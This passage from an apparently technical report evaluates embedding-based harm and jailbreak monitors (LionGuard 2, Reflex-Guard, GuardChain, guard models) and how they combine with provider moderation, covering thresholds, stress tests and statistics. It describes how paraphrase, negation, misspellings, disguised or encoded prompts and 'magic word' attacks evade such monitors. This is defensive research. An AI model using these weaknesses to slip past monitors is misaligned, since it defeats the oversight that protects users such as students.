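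Search results are also sensitive to wording. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. Paraphrasing the queries lowered ranking quality by 13% to 20%, and swapping in synonyms lowered it by 22% to 27%. Search has to rank many similar documents, so these figures probably overstate the effect on a monitor, but it still seems worth testing monitors on synonyms as well as full paraphrases.

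A better encoder may reduce the effect of paraphrase. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search tool that ranks the components of a language model by their relevance to a query. The rankings for a query and its paraphrase had a correlation of 0.50 when the tool used MiniLM and 0.85 when it used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, because Frank and Afli found that paraphrase reduced the performance of the smallest of three Qwen3 encoders slightly less than that of the two larger ones.

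### Small changes that reverse the meaning

A monitor's score should barely change when someone only rewords a message, but it often should change when someone adds "not". Embeddings tend to change more with rewording than with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. For one encoder, gte-base, the cosine similarity was 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation.

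That headline is an extreme case. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation to the original sentence 77% of the time. When people had rated the pair as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time, so reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding about as far as losing an important detail did.

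Training on web search partly explains this, because it rewards an encoder mainly for matching the topic. Averaging over tokens also contributes, since "not" directly supplies only about 2% of the average in a 45-word sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a 44-word sentence about funding for scholars changed its embedding less (cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original) than adding two words of emphasis did (0.96).

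High similarity doesn't mean that a head will give both sentences the same score. If two embeddings of length one have cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c). For a linear head with weights w,

|w·e − w·e′| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2c).

If the original and rewritten texts have unit-length embeddings with cosine similarity c = 0.95, the distance between the embeddings is 0.32. If the head's weight vector has length 10, the score can change by up to 3.2, enough to lower the probability of harm from 0.73 to 0.10. The score changes that much only if the embedding moves parallel to the weight vector. If the embedding moves in a random direction among 1,024 dimensions, the typical change is about 3.2/√1024, or 0.1, and a drop of that size lowers the probability only to 0.71.

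The head can therefore use negation if the encoder represents it consistently and the training data shows that it matters. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that an encoder that matches texts with images represents negation with some consistency. Adding "not" to a phrase moved the embedding by 31% of its length, and the movements for different phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper concludes that the embedding contains the negation but the usual similarity score does not use it. However, the phrases were very short, and "not" would probably have a weaker effect on the embedding of a long message.

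Cao's second experiment supports the same conclusion for sentence encoders. It used a harder test, combining negation with opposites, in which an encoder has to pick the true paraphrase from three sentences. Cao then kept the encoders frozen and used 200 examples to learn which embedding dimensions best separated paraphrases from wrong answers, giving those dimensions more weight.

| Encoder | Simple negation (%) | Harder test (%) | Harder test, reweighted (%) |
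|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71 | 32 | 45 |
| gte-base | 79 | 48 | 66 |
| bge-large | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| multilingual-e5 | 76 | 70 | 80 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84 | 66 | 81 |

Reweighting raised the average score of eight recent encoders from 59% to 74% on the harder test. A linear head also learns a weight for each position, so it should pick up some of the same information. The encoder still matters a lot. Before reweighting, all-mpnet-base-v2 did no better than guessing, while the larger gte-Qwen2-7B scored 82%.

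Another remedy is to fine-tune the encoder. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place sentences farther from their negations. The encoder is then no longer frozen, and Cao warns that such training may harm tasks that depend on the topic. For a school, it is probably simpler to add a few hundred pairs to the classifier head's training data, such as a threat and a sincere statement that the writer would never carry it out.

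### LionGuard 2's noise test

Tan and colleagues tested how random misspellings affect a harm monitor. They made five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench and randomly changed letters, capitals and punctuation in the copies. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| System | Clean text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 64.0 | 52.2 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |

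On misspelled text, LionGuard 2 lost 1.5 points and OpenAI's moderation service lost 11.8. LionGuard 2's encoder also comes from OpenAI, so an embedding can keep information about harm despite misspellings even when the same company's moderation service handles them poorly. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* suggests that training on messy web text may make encoders less sensitive to spelling, though its results don't prove this.

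Misspellings shouldn't make harm easier to detect, but they could make a monitor flag more texts of every kind, which may explain why LionGuard 1's F1 improved. Suppose a monitor catches 45% of 500 harmful texts and flags 5% of 500 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.60. If misspellings raise these rates to 60% and 15%, F1 rises to 0.69 even though false alarms have tripled. Tan and colleagues don't report the two rates separately, so this explanation remains a guess. Without those rates, it's also possible that LionGuard 2's small loss in F1 came with a larger change in false alarms.

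SGHateCheck, a set of short test sentences about hate in Singapore's languages, includes hateful sentences with misspellings. LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 98.8 on the Singlish sentences, so it must have caught at least 97.6% of the hateful ones.

Random errors are a weak test of evasion, because most of them fall on words that don't matter. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) tested deliberate alterations on older toxicity detectors. Every detector, including a fine-tuned BERT, lost at least a third of its recall.

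### Tamil and machine translation

LionGuard 2 performs worst in Tamil. Its F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts is 66.6, far above OpenAI's moderation system (7.4) but below Google's Model Armor (73.4) and the guard model LlamaGuard 4 (73.0).

A language model translated RabakBench's Tamil texts from English. LionGuard 2 did much worse on 108 new Tamil cases written by native speakers. It judged only 44 correctly, whereas flagging every case would have been correct for 72. Its weighted F1, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe cases, was 41.1. The native speakers had tried to write tricky cases, so the drop isn't all due to language. But Chinese and Malay speakers had the same instructions, and LionGuard 2 judged 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay cases correctly.

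Some of the difficulty comes from the encoder. With Cohere's version 4 encoder, English sentences and their Tamil translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and the head's F1 on Tamil was 3.8. A head trained mostly on English and Singlish can't recognise a Tamil threat if the encoder places it far from the English version. Snowflake's encoder had a similarity of 0.74 and still did poorly, so close alignment isn't enough.

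Adding machine-translated training data made the monitor worse on all three Tamil tests, including RabakBench. The table gives F1 for each mix of training data.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% Singlish, 15% English (LionGuard 2) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
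| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

If the translations lost the toxicity, as Tan and colleagues suspect, the head was trained on harmless Tamil sentences labelled as harmful. Public English data helped with Tamil far more than translated Tamil did. This is encouraging for a school that has few messages in a student's first language, but it would still need real messages in that language to test the result.

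The test set needs harmless texts as well as harmful ones in each language. Reflex-Guard, a monitor that Ahmed and colleagues published in August 2026, uses an English encoder, but its test set includes 800 harmful prompts in Bengali. If the reported recall of 95.9% covers the whole test set, the monitor caught at least 87% of the Bengali prompts. But all the harmless prompts come from an English collection, so a head that flagged every Bengali prompt would have done just as well.

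### Reflex-Guard and disguised prompts

Reflex-Guard shows how high overall recall can hide a complete failure. Ahmed and colleagues built it from 30,568 prompts and a 33-million-parameter encoder. They advertise 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds, but these figures come from different heads. The head with 95.9% recall took about 45 milliseconds, and the 37.6-millisecond head had 95.8% recall. Neither time includes overheads such as data conversion.

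They then tested the first head on harmful prompts that attackers had disguised in three ways. At the usual threshold of 0.25, it caught every prompt in two of the groups and none of the 60 in the third. It caught all 60 when the threshold was lowered to 0.03, but only 75% of them at 0.04 and none at 0.07.

The effect on false alarms is unclear because the paper's figures for harmless prompts conflict. If the highest score for a harmless prompt was 0.027, as reported, a threshold of 0.03 would produce no false alarms, but the reported precision implies some even at 0.25. The paper also reports that most of the disguised prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. If so, a threshold of 0.03 would have missed them, and their scores would overlap with those of harmless prompts.

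Even if the figures were consistent, the 0.03 threshold could miss a different disguise that scores lower, because Ahmed and colleagues chose it after seeing how these 60 prompts scored. They suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts that show signs of a disguise. This would limit false alarms but would work only for disguises the operator already knows. They leave attacks that use paraphrase or translation to future work.

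Another group contained 100 encoded prompts. Reflex-Guard caught all of them because it decoded them before embedding them. Without decoding, it caught 7%, so restoring text to a readable form before embedding is worth the small effort.

*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that altered text can reduce the performance of embedding classifiers to close to chance, and that correcting a bias in the embedding space recovers much of the lost performance.

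### Stress-testing a monitor

A stress test starts with labelled harmful and harmless messages that the head hasn't trained on. The operator rewrites each one at least once and keeps the rewrite paired with its original. Paraphrases, misspellings and translations need to be scored separately, because a monitor can handle one well and fail on another. A language model can write most of the rewrites. For deliberate evasion, it is better to ask people who know how the users talk, as Tan and colleagues did with native speakers.

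People have to check whether each rewrite is still harmful. If 13% of the rewrites had lost their harmful meaning, a perfect monitor would appear to have a recall of only 87%. Kurita and colleagues offer a good model for this check. They took 200 comments, half of them toxic, and had two people rate each original and two others rate each altered version. Nobody saw both versions of a comment, so no one could guess the expected answer. The original was rated more toxic than the altered version 14% of the time, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the alterations generally preserved the comments' toxicity, but an operator should still relabel or remove individual rewrites whose meaning has changed.

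The main result is the change in recall at a fixed false positive rate. The operator finds the threshold that flags, say, 2% of the harmless originals and measures recall on the harmful originals, then repeats this for the rewrites with a new threshold that flags 2% of the harmless ones. Unlike F1, this comparison can't improve just because the monitor flags more of everything. The operator should also report the false positive and false negative rates on the rewrites at the original threshold, which the monitor will use. If recall falls only at the original threshold, the problem is the threshold, because the head still separates harmful from harmless texts.

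Suppose the test has 200 harmful pairs.

| | Rewrite caught | Rewrite missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Original missed | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Recall falls from 80% to 72%. To find the uncertainty, let b be the 20 pairs in which only the original was caught, c the 4 in which only the rewrite was caught, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the change is

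√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 2.4 percentage points, so the true loss is probably between 3 and 13 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 messages, the same recalls would have given a range from no loss to 16 points. Pairing makes the test more precise because most messages get the same result in both versions.

Testing a monitor on several rewrites of each message gives a better measure of how easily users can evade it. If the monitor catches 90% of rewrites and its misses are independent, it catches all five rewrites of a message only 59% of the time. The 59% is more relevant to users who are trying to evade the monitor, since the 90% average describes those who aren't.

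The test also needs edits that should change the label, because a monitor that gave every text the same score would be stable under any rewording. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a measure for embeddings that uses both kinds of edit. It takes the smallest squared distance that a meaning-changing edit moves the embedding and subtracts the largest squared distance for a meaning-preserving edit. A positive result means that every meaning-changing edit moves the embedding further than any meaning-preserving one. For the sentence about funding for scholars, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04 for the negation and 0.08 for the added emphasis, so the result is −0.04. An operator can apply the same idea to the head's scores, limiting the meaning-changing edits to those that turn a harmful message into a harmless one or the reverse.

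Rewrites can also go into the training data, as long as none of their originals are in the test set. Kurita and colleagues found that training on altered text restored part of the lost recall but made performance on ordinary text slightly worse. The test should also include kinds of rewriting that the training data lacks, since people trying to avoid detection won't limit themselves to the kinds the operator thought of.

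## Adding the monitor to a provider's moderation

An independent monitor usually reads messages that the chatbot's maker has already screened. The operator therefore needs to know how many harmful messages the monitor catches that the provider misses, and how many false alarms come with them. What matters is the monitor's recall on the provider's misses:

combined recall = provider recall + (1 − provider recall) × monitor recall on the provider's misses.

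Suppose people send a chatbot a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The provider catches 80% of these and misses 200. The monitor has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it raises 9,990 false alarms. The table shows what the monitor adds if its errors are unrelated to the provider's, and what it adds if it catches only 30% of the provider's misses.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
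|---|---|---|
| Monitor's recall on the provider's misses | 70% | 30% |
| Extra harmful messages caught | 140 | 60 |
| Combined recall | 94% | 86% |
| False alarms per extra catch | 71 | 167 |

The monitor's overall recall is 70% in both columns. In the second column, it catches 640 of the 800 messages that the provider caught, but only 60 of the 200 that the provider missed. A monitor with 70% recall could catch none of the provider's misses or all of them, so combined recall could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

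Some overlap is likely, because some messages are hard for any detector. Suppose half of the harmful messages are easy and half are hard. The provider catches all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, which is 80% overall. The monitor catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, which is 70% overall. The provider misses only hard messages, so the monitor catches only 45% of those misses and adds 90 messages instead of 140.

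### What a second check changes

A second check, by a person or a slower model, covers only the messages that the monitor flags. In the example, that is 10,690 messages, about 1% of the total. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 89 hours.

Suppose a language model does the check, confirming 90% of the genuine alerts and clearing 95% of the false ones, which leaves about 500 false alarms. If the errors are unrelated, the extra catches fall from 140 to 126, and there are about four false alarms for each. If the errors overlap, the extra catches fall from 60 to 54, with about nine false alarms for each.

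With a second check in place, the operator can set a lower threshold on the monitor, as in the Ash app's two-stage design. If the lower threshold catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, 50,850 messages go to the second check. If the second check's rates stay the same as before, it would confirm 810 harmful messages instead of 630, but leave about 2,500 false alarms instead of 500.

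The operator should measure the second check's error rates on messages that the monitor has flagged. Flagged messages that are harmless tend to look harmful, so a model that clears 95% of false alarms on ordinary text may do worse on them. The second check can't catch harmful messages that the monitor missed.

### Thresholds

A provider's recall depends on where it sets its threshold. OpenAI's moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes/no flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the API does not expose the threshold that turns a score into a flag. An operator can instead apply its own threshold to the scores.

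A badly placed threshold can make a good detector look poor. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. AUC was often higher than accuracy, which they took as a sign that thresholds caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, Google's Perspective API had an AUC of 0.829, but at its threshold it missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones.

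Lowering the threshold on a service like that might catch many of the same texts as adding a monitor, so the monitor can look more useful than it is. In a fairer test, the operator lowers the provider's threshold until the provider alone raises as many false alarms as the provider and monitor together, then compares recall. If recall is just as high without the monitor, the monitor isn't worth building.

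This test works for a moderation API but not for the filters inside ChatGPT, which a school cannot see or adjust. Running the API on the same messages is only a rough substitute, because its flags are a poor guide to what a particular chatbot will refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested OpenAI's systems on material that should need little or no moderation. The moderation API flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The API most often flagged topics that are sensitive in China, whereas GPT-4.1 most often refused questions about political figures and GPT-5 most often refused questions about abortion.

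### LionGuard 2 against commercial moderation

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with commercial services on 17 test sets. The table gives F1 out of 100 on four of them.

| System | RabakBench, Singlish | GovTech's own test | OpenAI's benchmark | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 65.4 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
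| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 36.8 | 74.8 | 51.3 |

LionGuard 2 beat OpenAI's service by 24 points on Singlish but scored lowest of the five on OpenAI's own benchmark. A monitor trained on local text can clearly do much better on that text than a general service, but the size of the Singlish lead calls for some caution. LionGuard 2's four authors also created RabakBench, and both use the same six harm categories. Tan and colleagues also cite the RabakBench paper for how they chose their labelling models, so the same models may have labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data.

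The team had to translate the other services' categories into its own six, and not every category has a counterpart. For example, OpenAI's service has no category for conduct that is legal but socially condemned, so it can lose points for clearing a text that its own policy allows.

Tan and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every system, although a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different systems. They don't report each system's false positive rate, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's lower F1 comes from misses, false alarms or both.

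The results also vary by type of harm. This table gives F1 for single categories.

| Harm | LionGuard 2, RabakBench | OpenAI, RabakBench | LionGuard 2, BeaverTails | OpenAI, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, level 1 | 72.6 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 30.7 |
| Illegal activity | 59.1 | 26.0 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| Violence | 40.0 | 57.7 | 21.6 | 39.1 |
| Self-harm, level 1 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 50.8 | 70.9 |

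OpenAI's service did better than LionGuard 2 on violence and self-harm in both test sets. A school that mainly worries about self-harm would have less reason to choose LionGuard 2 than its overall scores suggest. The paper gives no LionGuard 2 score for self-harm at the more severe level 2.

### Why a higher F1 isn't enough

A monitor can have a higher F1 than the provider and still catch no harmful messages that the provider missed. Suppose a provider catches 60 of 100 harmful messages and raises 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55. A monitor that catches 50 of the 60 harmful messages the provider caught, and no others, has an F1 of 0.63 if it raises 10 false alarms.

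Tan and colleagues give examples of requests in local slang that LionGuard 2 flagged but OpenAI's moderation did not. Because these examples were selected, they show that such requests exist, but not that they are common.

In the cases that native speakers wrote to test LionGuard 2, it caught at least 18 harmful cases in Chinese and at least 39 in Malay that OpenAI's service missed. These minimums follow from the error counts. In Chinese, OpenAI's service misclassified 54 of the 117 cases. Only 19 of the 117 were safe, so at least 35 of its errors were harmful cases it missed. LionGuard 2 made only 17 errors in Chinese, so it missed at most 17 of those 35.

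Of the 237 harmful Chinese and Malay cases, LionGuard 2 therefore caught at least 57 (24%) that OpenAI's service missed. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 made too many errors for this method to show any gain. The speakers chose tricky cases and labelled them by GovTech's definitions, so the share would probably be different in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's service might also have caught some of the 57 at a lower threshold.

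### Independent audits of moderation services

Audits by outside researchers show where a provider's moderation is likely to have gaps. The table gives the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured for the two services they found most consistent.

| Test set | OpenAI, hate missed | OpenAI, harmless flagged | Amazon, hate missed | Amazon, harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, implicit hate | 33.2% | 5.6% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
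| SBIC, implicit hate | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Civil Comments, long and explicit | 25.6% | 17.1% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| HateXplain, short and explicit | 8.9% | 41.1% | 20.0% | 44.2% |

OpenAI's 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the test set was hateful, so the paper's reported accuracy of 70.3% on the same test implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful text. With that correction, it missed more than half of the implicit hate in both collections.

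A head trained on frozen embeddings might fill part of this gap on SBIC. Cheremetiev and colleagues' best head had a macro F1 of 85.7 there, though they trained it on posts from the same collection. OpenAI has replaced its moderation model since Hartmann's team ran its tests in 2024, so an operator should repeat those tests before relying on these rates.

A provider's moderation and an embedding monitor may make some of the same errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that the moderation services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Embedding heads can make the same mistake, as Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier did with harmless tweets about Jewish people. Combining two systems with this fault wouldn't remove it, because a message counts as flagged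 if either system flags it.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems, four moderation systems and four general language models, on 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed way. None of the systems reliably matched these judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the general models explicit definitions changed the reasons they gave more than their decisions.

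The paper's results for OpenAI's moderation service need checking. The paper describes the service as returning scores but also reports that the service produced free-text explanations, which a service that returns only scores couldn't do.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both are openly available guard models, not the filters inside those companies' chatbots. If a provider's filter missed harmful messages at similar rates, the monitor in the opening example would have far more than 200 missed messages to look for.

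Real failures may be even harder to catch. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 conversations containing publicly documented chatbot failures and wrote a corrected version of each. They ran ten moderation systems on both versions and concluded that current systems leave a significant gap. This may be partly because more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which most harm filters aren't built to detect.

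The paired conversations are useful for an operator to copy, but the scoring needs to change. For systems that read one message at a time, a flag on the user's message counted as a catch in the original conversation, but only flags on the chatbot's messages could count as false alarms in the corrected version. A system that wrongly flagged the user's opening question would therefore have gained a catch without a penalty.

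### GuardChain

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how two detectors with different weaknesses work together. Their system, GuardChain, is a cascade that screens prompts for jailbreaks. It uses word counts rather than sentence embeddings, but its problems could affect any cascade.

The first stage searches for fixed patterns. The second is LightGBM, a tree-based classifier that here works mainly from word counts. It blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65 and allows one that scores below 0.35. Only prompts in between go to the third stage, Mamba-130M, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks.

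The team collected 43,523 prompts from nine sources. For one test, they split the prompts at random. For another, they held out five sources, which gave them a test set of 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

| Detector | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Attacks caught, new sources | Harmless prompts flagged, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 3% |
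| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 42% |
| GuardChain | 0.911 | 0.573 | 40% | 7% |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 100% | 100% |

On familiar sources, the team compared Mamba's errors with those of a support vector machine trained on word counts. Of the prompts that either detector got wrong, both got only 23% wrong, and the paper concludes that the two fail on different inputs. That overlap is low but far above chance. Each detector got about 4% of the 5,924 test prompts wrong, so if their errors were unrelated, they would share about nine (2%), compared with the nearly 90 that a 23% overlap implies.

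The overlap also came only from familiar sources. On new sources, at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%, got confidently benign scores from LightGBM and never reached Mamba. The paper puts this figure at 2,307, or 72%, but its own results show that 2,307 is the number of attacks the first two stages missed. Mamba then caught 397 of those, so they must have reached it.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction. Mamba alone caught 98% of the attacks from new sources, but GuardChain caught only 40% because most of them never reached Mamba. Passing on only the uncertain cases works if the first detector's mistakes have middling scores, but LightGBM, the first detector, gave very low scores to many attacks whose vocabulary was missing from its training data. Widening the band of uncertain scores from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 raised F1 on new sources only from 0.478 to 0.573.

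Mamba's result on new sources is less impressive than it looks. It flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, and its F1 was slightly below what flagging every prompt would give. It may also have trained on these sources, because the team used one version of Mamba for all the tests and the random split put all nine sources into the training data.

The contrast between Mamba and word counts may mostly reflect which sources each detector had seen in training. Gemma-2B, a language model that the team also fine-tuned, had an F1 of 0.795 when trained without the five held-out sources and 0.997 when trained on the mixed data. An appendix reports an F1 of 0.991 for LightGBM on the same test, apparently also after training on the mixed data.

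GuardChain did worse than LightGBM alone, even on familiar sources. Adding the pattern search, which classified 18% of the prompts, lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. Mamba received only 2% of the prompts and raised F1 to 0.911. A weak early stage can damage a cascade if later stages can't correct its mistakes.

The band of uncertain scores also has to suit the detector's threshold. When the team applied GuardChain to toxicity, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, and the fixed settings sent 99.5% of texts to Mamba. The paper suggests a narrow band around the actual threshold, such as 0.10 to 0.20.

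An embedding head could also make confident mistakes on new sources. Galinkin and Sablotny's jailbreak detector missed 81% of the attacks in ToxicChat, though they don't report how confident its scores were. Majhi and colleagues' closest equivalent to an embedding head was a support vector machine trained on Mamba's averaged internal states. On familiar sources, it caught 95.6% of attacks and flagged 4.7% of harmless prompts, slightly worse than LightGBM's 95.9% and 2.5%. They don't report its results on new sources.

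Guard models' confidence isn't fully reliable either. *Safety-Flag* found that, on benchmarks without known overlap with the models' training data, their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. An operator should therefore run the monitor on every message, even those the provider scores as clearly safe. If that costs too much, the operator can run it on a random sample of the apparently safe messages to see what the provider's moderation misses.

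### Measuring the overlap

No published study seems to have run an embedding monitor and a provider's moderation on the same messages and recorded which harmful ones each missed. The accuracy figures for LionGuard 2 give only a lower limit, on a small set of difficult cases.

The closest published work is probably *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by the similarity of their embeddings. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group's average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

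The groups where the two measures disagreed showed specific weaknesses in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications, computer security questions and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

This shows that grouping texts by embedding can help find a provider's errors, but it doesn't measure what a monitor would add. The embeddings only grouped the conversations. A language model judged them, and the team treated its ratings as the truth, so any errors it shared with the classifiers would stay hidden. A correlation between group averages also doesn't show whether the two methods agree about individual conversations. Because the tool detects patterns across many conversations, it can't find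 a rare case such as one student in danger.

An operator can measure the added catches by reviewing messages that the monitor flagged and the provider didn't. In the opening example with unrelated errors, there would be about 10,130 of these if the provider raised no false alarms, and 140 of them would be harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 14 harmful messages, which puts the total between about 80 and 240. That is enough to show that the monitor catches harmful messages the provider misses, but a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how many.

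Reviewing those messages doesn't reveal the harmful ones that both systems missed. A common way to estimate the total number of harmful messages uses the overlap:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ is the number of harmful messages that the provider caught, n₂ is the number that the monitor caught and m is the number that both caught. With unrelated errors, the example gives 800 × 700 / 560 = 1,000, which is correct. With overlapping errors, m is 640 and the estimate falls to 875. The operator would then think that the two systems together had caught 98% of harmful messages, when the true figure is 86%. A random sample of messages that neither system flagged is a safer check.

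### What happens after a flag

The combined-recall formula counts a message as caught as soon as either system flags it, whether or not anyone acts on the flag. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the Canadian province of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to a deadly school shooting but failed to warn the police. If this is true, the detector worked, and a second one would have helped only if its alerts had gone to someone who would act on them.

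These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI faces many other lawsuits, including eight that US states announced on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. A claim that appears in all eight complaints therefore shouldn't be counted as eight separate pieces of evidence.

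*Clio* reports that authorised Anthropic staff review suspicious groups of conversations, and that the company has removed accounts for coordinated abuse and for reselling access to Claude. It generally doesn't remove an account for a single sexually explicit request. The paper doesn't give the share of flags that lead to any action. Removing an account also wouldn't alert a school that a student needed help.

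A missed flag doesn't always lead to harm either. *Clio* notes that Claude may refuse a request the classifiers miss, and the Ash chatbot offered crisis resources in nearly all the conversations its detector missed. A refusal or a helpline number may be enough for some users, but the school still wouldn't know about the conversation.

The operator should therefore count only the provider flags that lead to a useful response. Suppose the provider acts usefully on one flag in ten, whether or not the monitor also catches the message. In the example with overlapping errors, the monitor caught 640 messages that the provider had also flagged, and the provider did not act usefully on 576 of them. The monitor adds these 576 messages as well as the 60 that the provider missed, for a total of 636. This lowers the number of false alarms per added message from 167 to about 16.

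The same adjustment applies to the monitor's own alerts. If the school's staff have time to look at only half of them, chosen at random, the 636 messages become 318.

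## Other monitors an outside party could run

An outside party that can read a conversation has alternatives to a classifier head on frozen embeddings. It can run a guard model, ask a general language model to judge the text, or train an activation probe on a model it hosts itself. These options differ in accuracy, cost, and how much the outside party depends on another company.

### Guard models

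A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a guard model can learn distinctions that a frozen encoder's embeddings don't capture.

Tan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pilot for LionGuard 2, using 31,000 Singlish sentences. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| Monitor | GovTech's own test | RabakBench, Singlish | Training |
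|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen OpenAI embeddings | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on an A100 graphics chip |
| Snowflake encoder, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a T4 graphics chip |

The guard model did four points better on RabakBench and slightly worse on GovTech's own test. The paper says that frozen embeddings matched both fine-tuned models, but they beat the fine-tuned Snowflake encoder by 9 and 18 points, so fine-tuning did not make up for starting with a weaker encoder.

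The guard's performance on Singlish depended largely on local training. As released, Llama Guard 3 scored 55.2 on the same Singlish benchmark. But on OpenAI's English benchmark, the released guard scored 82.2 and LionGuard 2 scored 70.5. An English-speaking school with no labelled messages could reasonably start with a ready-made guard.

Training for sixteen hours on one chip is practical if the operator rarely retrains. The compute needed to run the monitor matters more, because Llama Guard 3 has about 30 times as many parameters as EmbeddingGemma 2 and applies them to every token.

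Newer guards are much smaller. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Na fine-tuned all its weights, along with three linear heads, on 127,465 labelled conversations. The heads predict whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether an answer is a refusal. LeanGuard's average F1 over the three tasks was 82.90. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 82.05 with about one billion parameters and 82.50 with three billion.

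Na trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning to isolate its effect. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When a guard generated new reasoning for the same text, its verdict changed only about 5% of the time. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, so reasoning could still help with harder cases such as matched pairs.

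Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation that a reasoning guard does. The estimate assumes the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it generates, but language models normally store and reuse earlier computation. With reuse, LeanGuard would need about a quarter of the computation for a 500-token input and 100 tokens of reasoning. The saving in time could be larger, because the reasoning guard has to generate its reasoning one token at a time.

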